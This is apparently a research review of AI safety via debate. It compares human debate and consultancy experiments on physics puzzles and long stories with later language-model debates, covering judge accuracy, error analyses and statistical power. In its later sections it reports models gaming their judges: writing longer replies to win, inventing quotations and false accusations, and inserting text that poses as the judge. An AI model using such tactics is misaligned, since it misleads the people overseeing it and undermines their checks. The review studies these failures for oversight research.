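People using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and 18 to 28 points higher than people without it. These figures come from only four people per task. The researchers left out one person from each group whose unaided score was far higher than the others' (89% on QuALITY and 84% on MMLU), because the design requires people who know less than the model.

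Participants found that the most reliable method for QuALITY was to ask the model for a quotation and then search the story for it. The model was less useful on questions of interpretation, where it tended to make things up or rely on weak hints in the text. Participants also believed some of its confident false claims. When the weighted vote on a QuALITY question was at the scale's maximum confidence, it was wrong 12% of the time.

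This experiment used a single assistant with no assigned answer and no opponent, so it was not a debate. The assistant's developers had trained it to be helpful. The instructions suggested asking it for the best arguments for and against each option, but nothing rewarded it for winning. Bowman and colleagues listed debate as a separate technique, which needs training that sets the two sides against each other. They pointed out that debate is a harder test for people, because a model defending a wrong answer is under pressure to find the most compelling evidence for it.

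The gain on QuALITY is also not comparable with the 2022 debate results, because the people working alone had only the story, without the snippets that had already helped judges in the April study.

### Longer debates with judges who cannot see the story

The New York University group began piloting longer debates in autumn 2022 and collected its data from February to August 2023. Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi and David Rein led the study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years.

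The researchers chose hard questions about science-fiction stories. Most hurried readers had answered them wrong, while all the careful readers had answered them right. The careful readers had also said that the questions took more than a sentence or two of context to answer. The judge saw the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, but not the story.

The judge began by stating how likely each answer seemed. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge, the first debater and the second debater took turns until the judge ended the debate. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, and debaters could use up to 250 of these for quotations, which the software checked against the story and highlighted. The judge could ask questions, request particular passages and tell the debaters what they still had to prove. Dishonest debaters often took longer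 to write, which was one of the tells that had worried Irving and Askell, so the judge saw each pair of speeches only when both were finished.

Judges earned an hourly wage, but also competed on a leaderboard. Their score for a debate was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who gives each answer 50% at the start and stops there scores −1. One who is 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.15 before the penalty, and one who is 99% sure of the wrong answer scores about −6.6. The penalty was there to stop judges from prolonging the debate until they had seen most of the story. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer, with no penalty for length.

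The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. This consultant has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The judge still sees both answers and decides when to stop. Consultants could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so that judges could receive the same amount of material per round in both conditions.

Consultancy is meant to represent a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model may be misleading its rater. In the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said the 2023 study was the first to use consultancy as a baseline for debate. Researchers have continued to use it, for example in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025).

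### One question in both formats

The researchers published transcripts of one question they had run both ways. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in *The Cool War*, sells ammunition to two Cubans. The right answer is that he wants a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wants the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

The dishonest debater had a strong quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater quoted a later scene, in which the Cubans are under arrest and say that "a fat little Russian" has framed them. After the first round, the judge thought the wrong answer was 70% likely. After the second, the judge leaned towards the right answer and asked how the framing had worked. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, which he had taken from the Cubans,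 in a stolen car, and pointed out that the opponent's scene came earlier in the story. The dishonest debater did not dispute this, and the judge finished 99% sure of the right answer.

In the consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer and kept returning to the line about the United States. The judge worked much harder than the one in the debate, demanding verified quotations, asking for the beginning and end of the story, and asking what evidence someone might use for the other answer. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans had been caught with arms, but left out that they claimed to have been framed. The consultant also quoted Pashkov pocketing the invoice without saying what he did with it. After eleven turns from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

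The researchers selected this example because debate succeeded and consultancy failed, so it isn't evidence of how often that happens. It does show how an opponent can help a judge. The judge in the consultancy suspected that something was missing but didn't know the story well enough to ask for it, while the honest debater knew which scene to quote.

### Accuracy and effort

The study included 250 sessions with human experts:

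| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judges' accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Average share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Average judge's score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

Debates were more accurate than consultancies and about a third shorter. Judges in consultancies would have scored better on average if they had given each answer 50% at the start and ended the session. In another 163 sessions, with the language model GPT-4 in place of the human experts, there was no significant difference between the formats.

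The difference in accuracy between the human formats was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). By the usual formula, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points, so the benefit could be very large or close to nothing. That calculation treats the sessions as independent, though the same people judged many of them and some questions came up more than once. When the researchers allowed for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.049.

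The researchers also did not assign sessions to the two formats at random. They started collecting debates in February but only developed consultancy in June, and some participants changed in between. By the time regular feedback sessions began, participants were experienced at debates but still learning to handle consultants, which may have favoured debate. But judges in the later sessions had more experience of the stories and of weighing evidence, which may have favoured consultancy.

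The study's two best judges were also co-authors, and they were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. Without those debates, accuracy falls from 84% to about 80%. The 84% therefore depends partly on people who had designed the experiment and thought a great deal about how to judge it. The drop doesn't show that the result is wrong, because removing the best performers always lowers an average.

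Michael has estimated that each human debate took around two hours of people's time in total, and the study took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results. In a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman said that the students had come in for several hours a week over several months and had discussed at length how to debate and judge carefully. Bowman found the 84% figure "somewhat reassuring and also somewhat worrying", because all that work had still not produced perfect accuracy.

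### The mistakes that remained

The researchers read every debate and consultancy in which the judge had chosen the wrong answer, and recorded what had gone wrong. A single mistake could have several causes. The most common were:

| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
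| Dishonest side exploited a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

These percentages are based on only about 25 mistakes in each format, so small differences between them mean little. The researchers argued that most mistakes in debates could be avoided by requiring judges to wait another round before deciding, and by using more skilled honest debaters, who would find better evidence. In consultancies, greater skill would make the main problem worse, because dishonest consultants, who already deceived judges 40% of the time, would be better at hiding evidence.

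The researchers acknowledged a difficulty with this argument. It is fairly easy to notice that an honest debater overlooked a good quotation, but to identify a good lie that a dishonest debater overlooked, someone has to invent the lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it. The list of mistakes therefore includes missed opportunities only for the honest side, and accuracy might not rise if both sides improved.

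Judges were also too confident when nearly certain. In debates where they gave an answer at least a 95% chance of being correct, they were right 88% of the time. Bowman said that judges had confidently chosen the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions, and he saw no easy way to make the method really robust. He was particularly concerned that people might have blind spots that training could not remove and that debaters could learn to exploit.

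This matters for the version of debate that New York University and Anthropic were developing. According to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, it has no imposed structure, the judge evaluates the whole exchange, and a debate can end undecided if neither side makes a complete case. The last rule is meant to reduce the harm from obfuscated arguments, because a judge who can't follow an argument doesn't have to accept or reject it. It works only if judges can tell when they haven't seen enough. The rule also makes this version less ambitious than the 2018 proposal, which was intended to cover cases where even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any judge. Bowman said the newer approach fails in those cases.

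The 2023 team did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. This is weak evidence against OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI looked for tricky questions and tried to break its protocol, and a few quotations could usually settle the questions in the 2023 study.

### Why the researchers thought the result had changed

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* gives three main reasons why debate might have succeeded here after failing in 2022.

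In the earlier studies, debaters knew that nobody would challenge their last argument. The 2023 debates had no fixed length, and the judge could always ask for another round, so a debater who lied always risked being challenged. The researchers suspected that this made debaters more truthful and gave judges more reason to believe a claim the opponent hadn't refuted. Debaters used fewer quotations per round than consultants, which fits this explanation, because a debater can sometimes rely on the opponent's silence while a consultant has to prove almost everything.

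Judges could ask questions. When the team piloted debates without judge questions, judges' basic misunderstandings went uncorrected, debaters kept arguing over the same points, and honest debaters agreed to stop too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been.

Finally, judges in the 2023 experiment couldn't read the story, so they had only the arguments to go on. The 2022 judges may have learned more by skimming the story than by reading the arguments, and so paid the arguments little attention. Before the 2023 debates, 91% of judges' estimates were between 45% and 55%, so they had almost no idea which answer was right.

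These explanations are plausible, but apart from the informal pilots, the researchers did not test them separately. They also warned against comparing the accuracy figures directly, because the questions and the judges' access to the story differed. Still, the result is evidence against the October 2022 paper's broad conclusion that debate does not help with reading comprehension, because the judges started from roughly 50% and reached 84% on questions about the same kind of story.

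### What beating consultancy means

The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and snippets from both sides, while the 2023 study tested whether two opposing experts are better than one who may be lying. The results are compatible because a judge without the story may do better with two experts than with one, even if a judge who has the story and both sides' evidence gains nothing from their arguments.

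The difference between debate and consultancy might come from the quotations judges see rather than from the arguments. Both sides choose quotations in a debate, but one person chooses all of them in a consultancy, and a dishonest consultant may leave out the crucial scene. More than half of the mistakes in consultancies involved missing evidence of this kind. In April 2022, snippets from both sides had improved accuracy without any arguments, so the second expert's quotations could account for much of the benefit in 2023 as well. Researchers could test this by showing another group of judges only the quotations from each debate, but the 2023 study did not include such a group.

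A judge could also hear two consultants separately, one for each answer, with neither responding to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested this with language models. On easier questions, judges were right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with two consultants and 73.5% with one. On harder questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant in that experiment therefore came from hearing both sides rather than from the exchange between them. Human debaters may be better at rebuttal than those models were, so the same may not be true of the 2023 study.

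The baseline also depends on how often the consultant lies. If half of the consultants in the 2023 study were honest, the published figures imply that judges were right about 88% of the time with honest consultants and 60% of the time with dishonest ones. Suppose judges behaved the same way with a consultant who defended the right answer more often. They would match the 84% from debate once the consultant was honest about 86% of the time:

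0.86 × 88% + 0.14 × 60% ≈ 84%.

At that point, a judge could do slightly better by believing the consultant. The researchers chose an even split to represent the worst case and to make guessing equally useless in both formats, and they noted that a model trained on human feedback might be right more than half the time. The 2023 result is therefore most relevant when the judge has no reason to assume the adviser is honest. For a model that is usually right, a more useful comparison is with the accuracy of the model's own answers, or of a judge working alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues included the judge-alone comparison when they tested debate and consultancy with language models in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

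## How the experiments differ, and which differences explain the results

All the experiments in the table below used human judges, but they differed in many ways at once, so comparing any two of them can't isolate a single cause.

| Experiment | Who argued, and about what | What the judge could see | Time and turns | Test of success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, free text, 2019 | Staff and contractors, on physics puzzles | The debate | Ten minutes to an hour; short alternating turns | More than 90% correct | Fell short |
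| OpenAI, structured rounds, 2020 | Staff and recruits, mostly on physics puzzles | Mainly the last round | Five minutes; several rounds | More than 90% correct | Some arguments hid their flaw from both debaters |
| Perez and colleagues, 2019 | Programs that picked sentences, on school exam texts | One sentence for each answer | One turn | Accuracy against no text | 73.2% against 52.5% on RACE |
| Ought, 2020 | Staff, on claims about film reviews | One step of an argument, with quotes | One argument and one set of rebuttal quotes | Accuracy against the bare claim | 69% against 55% |
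| Parrish and colleagues, April 2022 | Freelance writers, on long stories | Story, snippets and arguments | 90 seconds; one turn | Accuracy against story and snippets | No gain from arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, October 2022 | Freelance writers, on long stories | Story, snippets and arguments | Up to five minutes for each of two judgments; two turns | Accuracy against story and snippets | No gain from arguments |
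| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023 | Mostly student debaters, on long stories | Arguments and quotations, but not the story | No time limit; 2.7 rounds on average | Accuracy against a single consultant | 84% against 74% |

The results disagree partly because the experiments defined success differently. The 84% in the last row, for example, would have missed OpenAI's target. Debates between language models can help explain the disagreement because researchers can change one condition and hold the others fixed. In most of these debates the judge was also a language model, so the findings apply to human judges only by analogy.

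### Access to the story

Debate helped with long stories when judges could not open them, and failed to help in the two studies where they could. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the researchers again hid the stories from the judges, but had language models argue for three rounds. Some of the judges were people and some were models:

| Judges | No help | One consultant | Debate |
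|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The benefit appeared again with different debaters and judges. The researchers did not run debates in which the judge could read the story. When they gave a model judge the story without any debate, it was right 92.5% of the time, so a debate could have improved its accuracy only a little. Elasky and colleagues reasonably conclude from this line of work that some of the gain comes from finding evidence for the judge, not from better checking of claims.

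The April 2022 data provide slight evidence that judges given arguments were still mostly searching the story. Parrish and colleagues found that judges who did well with only the story also tended to do well when they had the arguments too (r = 0.43). Doing well with only the snippets was a weaker predictor (r = 0.15). These correlations are too rough to settle the question.

The choice of baseline exaggerates the contrast between hidden and visible stories, because the 2022 baseline already included snippets from both sides. The 54% for model judges also reflects how gullible they were. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge in the earlier experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. The researchers therefore trained a version of GPT-4 Turbo to judge less credulously, still without access to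 the story, and compared four ways of informing it:

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants in separate sessions, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side, neither answering the other | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points, but seven of those came from letting the judge compare both sides.

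Debate can still help when judges can see the task. Elasky and colleagues let model judges see both the problem and the proposed solution. Their score gave equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. Adding a critic raised this score by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three of their five pairs of models, although one of those gains fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the other two pairs, the score changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Kenton and colleagues had found smaller gains in 2024 with weak model judges that could see the task.

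The critic in this experiment could agree with the solution or reject it, so its choice was informative. Judges who benefited ended up within three points of the critic's own score. In the 2022 New York University studies, the researchers assigned the sides and one debater always opposed the right answer, so the judge could learn nothing from the opposition alone. Elasky and colleagues warn that their explanation of when debate helps does not apply neatly to debates with assigned sides.

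Access to the story is therefore a likely explanation of the 2022 results, but it cannot explain OpenAI's results, because the judges in the physics debates had no text to search.

### Time and turns

Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the failures. Accuracy barely changed when the New York University team varied judges' time limit between 60 and 120 seconds in its April study, and arguments did not help in its October study, when judges had up to ten minutes per question. OpenAI's debates failed even with capable judges who spent about an hour.

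A later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers made a model judge hasty by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the mathematics problems itself, and it gained more from the debate. The comparison with people is imperfect because the hasty model still read every word, while a person with 90 seconds may not read the arguments at all.

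The same experiment is the best evidence that extra turns can help, but with the normal judge a rebuttal brought no advantage. Other experiments with model judges agree:

- In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the judge was as accurate after one turn as after two. The researchers note that two other groups saw the same pattern in 2024.
- Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with debates that stopped after the opening statements. In the three pairs of models where the critic helped, the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

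Elasky and colleagues also ran preliminary tests in which the judge could ask questions, and found no significant effect on accuracy. This counts against the New York University team's suggestion that its 2023 debates succeeded partly because they were longer and judges could intervene. But language models may be bad at rebuttal, or at recognizing a good one. The students in 2023 were practised debaters, and nobody has repeated their experiment with the length fixed or the judge silent.

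Facing an opponent may also change how debaters write their arguments. The self-play researchers trained some models to win one-turn debates and others to persuade a judge as lone consultants. They then showed the judge one speech for each answer, so that the two formats looked identical. From halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with speeches from the debate-trained models, though the difference from the final consultant model was not significant. In the main two-turn experiment, debate training nearly doubled the number of quoted words in the speeches. The trained consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Debate training seems to discourage bare assertion, probably because it looks weak next to a rival's speech. The writers in 2022 already had an incentive to support their claims, since judges saw both arguments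 and the writers learned how many judges they had convinced.

### The skill of the debaters

Better debaters might have produced a benefit in 2022, when writers had only a few minutes per argument. In the 2023 study, debate beat consultancy when the debaters were human but not when they were GPT-4.

The strongest support comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The researchers built 20 debaters of different strengths from four language models, partly by generating several drafts of each speech and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. They then ran a tournament with a model judge and used the results to rate the debaters, as in chess. Debaters did better when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. When the researchers made consultants more persuasive, the judge became less accurate.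 The self-play study found a similar difference when it trained the models. Training debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four points, while training consultants had no clear effect on it.

Choosing the best of 16 drafts is mild pressure, though, because the model might have written any of them anyway. Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that the original model would almost never show. In early tests without a word limit in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic began writing much longer replies and soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. The researchers report in their summary that accuracy then collapsed. They had to limit critiques to 150 words, even though some real mistakes take longer to explain.

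Human judges have the same weakness. In the April 2022 study, they were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, whether or not it was right. The study's 500-character limit may have kept dishonest writers from exploiting this further. More skilful writers might therefore have helped judges in 2022, or misled them more effectively. The experiments with models support both possibilities, depending on how hard the researchers trained the debaters and what the rules allowed.

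### Attention and checking

Careless judging explains little of the difference in results. The April judges passed most of their attention checks, the October judges were the better half of a group the team had already screened, and OpenAI also reported failures with motivated judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* trained and screened its human judges, keeping 21 of 30 based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, without using the correct answers. This may have helped the judges reach 88% accuracy with debate, but the same pool reached only 78% with a consultant.

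A judge may read everything attentively without checking any of it. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem for itself. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge had done so in 78% to 100% of the sampled verdicts, with or without a critic. In one of the two pairs where debate did not help, the rate fell from 67% to 82% without a critic to 16% to 31% with one, because the judge had begun to report the disagreement instead of resolving it. The critics in both unsuccessful pairs were also no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and five pairs are too few to tell which problem mattered more.

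In 2022, Parrish and colleagues surveyed 28 judges after the October pilot. Most described general strategies such as looking for logical inconsistencies or asking which argument made the most sense. Many used the snippets to rule out an answer, which is a form of checking, but several chose the answer with the more detailed case. The software let judges click on a snippet to see it in the story, so a future study could measure checking directly by counting those clicks.

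### Questions without a clear answer

Some of the story questions had debatable answers, and the later studies filtered theirs more strictly. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous.

But ambiguity can hide only part of an effect. In the 2023 study, debaters considered about 13% of the official answers either totally ambiguous or probably wrong. If the same share of the 2022 questions were unanswerable, and arguments raised accuracy by 10 points on the rest, the overall gain would still be 8.7 points, which the April study should have detected easily. Ambiguity could hide a gain of that size only if most of the questions were unanswerable, and careful readers agreed on the answers far too often for that.

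Clear answers don't guarantee success either. The answers to OpenAI's physics puzzles came from a textbook. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, a computer could check every solution, but debate still made no difference in two of the five pairs.

### Whether honesty has an advantage

The most serious explanation is that honest debaters do not have the advantage that debate relies on. The main evidence for this is that OpenAI found arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. The tournament between language models is the strongest counterevidence, since debaters who defended the right answer won more often and gained more from being persuasive. However, that tournament's conditions favoured honesty. Debaters could quote the story, software marked which quotations were genuine, and the quotations supporting the right answer were usually better. In the talk *Empirical Progress on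 Debate*, Michael said that Google DeepMind researchers had found no benefit on closed-book exam questions, where there is no passage to quote.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides more recent evidence, again with a model judge. The researchers told Alice, the model that proposes solutions, to give wrong answers. Training rewarded Alice only for convincing the judge, and Alice gradually stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, apparently because this was the easier way to win.

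The critic, Bob, was rewarded for persuading the judge that Alice was wrong, even when she was right. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, and he behaved the same way whichever instructions he had received. With the hasty judge, he invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him.

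Two further tests separated knowing the truth from convincing someone of it. The researchers first trained Bob to say whether Alice's solutions were right, and he learned to do this accurately. They then rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, but he improved only slowly, which they attribute to a judge that was either inconsistent or stubborn. An honest expert can therefore know the answer and have an incentive to share it, yet still fail to convince the judge. OpenAI's honest debaters had the same difficulty with judges who did not understand displacement.

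The researchers are not very concerned about Bob's dishonesty, because they discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, debate succeeds if Alice's answers improve, even if some verdicts are wrong. They describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems in which the proposer's accuracy rose while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

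The human experiments measured whether the judge reached the right verdict, and a null result on that measure does not show that training with debate would fail. A null result would matter more if people planned to read debates and act on them. For physics, where judges have no quotations to rely on, the most plausible explanation of OpenAI's failures is still that honest debaters have no reliable advantage. The story experiments give much less reason to believe this, because the honest side did well once judges needed the debaters' evidence.

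### High reliability or a measurable gain

The researchers also disagree about what an experiment should try to show. In a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes wanted well-informed, well-trained human judges who "engage deeply", and a demanding standard, such as whether they reach the correct answer "with very high reliability". Barnes objected to the alternative, testing whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, because it takes so many judgments that each one has to be cheap and shallow.

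Irving agreed, and said the demanding standard distinguished Barnes's experiments from some of the later ones. He thought the later experiments were "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments. As a result, few researchers had studied the problem in detail. He hoped for more experiments with people and for question sets designed to provoke such arguments.

A rough calculation supports Barnes's objection. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 74% and 84% accuracy at the usual significance level, a study needs about 250 sessions in each format. If each session takes two hours of people's time, as Michael estimated for the 2023 debates, that is about 1,000 hours. The actual study had half as many sessions. By contrast, 20 careful debates can be enough to reject a protocol, because one that is 95% reliable has a less than 2% chance of producing four or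 more wrong verdicts in 20 debates.

Supporting a claim of reliability takes slightly more. Twenty-nine correct verdicts in a row would be reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 10%, provided the questions are typical and the dishonest debaters have found their best strategies. The second condition is hard to establish, and a larger sample does not help if every dishonest debater in it uses the same weak tactic.

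Meeting a reliability target does not show whether the debate produced the accuracy. The hidden-story design reduces this problem because judges start close to 50% accuracy, so a few sessions can show that something helped them. A control group is needed mainly to find out what helped.

A small gain can also look more impressive than it is when it is statistically significant. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debate almost certainly raised the model's best accuracy, but only from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%. The researchers give more weight to accuracy staying near its peak, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

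Barnes's standard is closer to what people need to know to supervise powerful AI systems. A method that raises a judge's accuracy from 60% to 75% passes a baseline test, but the judge still approves many false answers. Baselines are more useful for deciding which part of a protocol to keep.

In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau suggested a question that might suit both approaches, namely whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so the judge would have to weigh arguments about which proof is more natural. The answer could be checked in the textbook, but the debate would depend on the kind of expert taste that OpenAI's debaters had found hard to defend.

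### People as stand-ins for AI debaters

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* calls its human debaters a proxy for future AI systems. This was reasonable in 2023, because its researchers thought GPT-4 might not yet match people at argument or deception. But Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI is more persuasive than debate champions.

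In a debate both sides would be more persuasive, so greater persuasiveness does not by itself favour the liar. The outcome depends on whether extra skill helps true answers or false ones more, and experiments with people cannot show this for levels of skill that people do not have. Models can also learn tactics in training that human debaters may never try. When Google DeepMind's researchers trained a model without an opponent, it learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its answers. A student who wrote "the judge is convinced" in a speech would probably lose credibility.

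People also differ from AI debaters in what they know about each other. In his replies under the post with Brown-Cohen, Irving wrote that the theory assumes debaters of similar ability, such as two copies of one model, and that letting one see the other's reasoning would make it harder to hide a flaw. If one debater is much stronger, it may make arguments the other cannot answer. Two students or two freelance writers are never copies of each other, so an honest debater might lose to a better opponent even under rules that would work for AI.

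Experiments with human debaters support some conclusions better than others. If a person can escape a rule by feigning confusion or choosing ambiguous words, an AI system probably can too, so the tactics that OpenAI catalogued are still relevant. The successes of 2023 are harder to extend to AI debaters, because the judges faced liars with human skill and a few months of practice. Researchers no longer need people as debaters, but they still need human judges to learn how people decide. The 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Google DeepMind used only models as judges.
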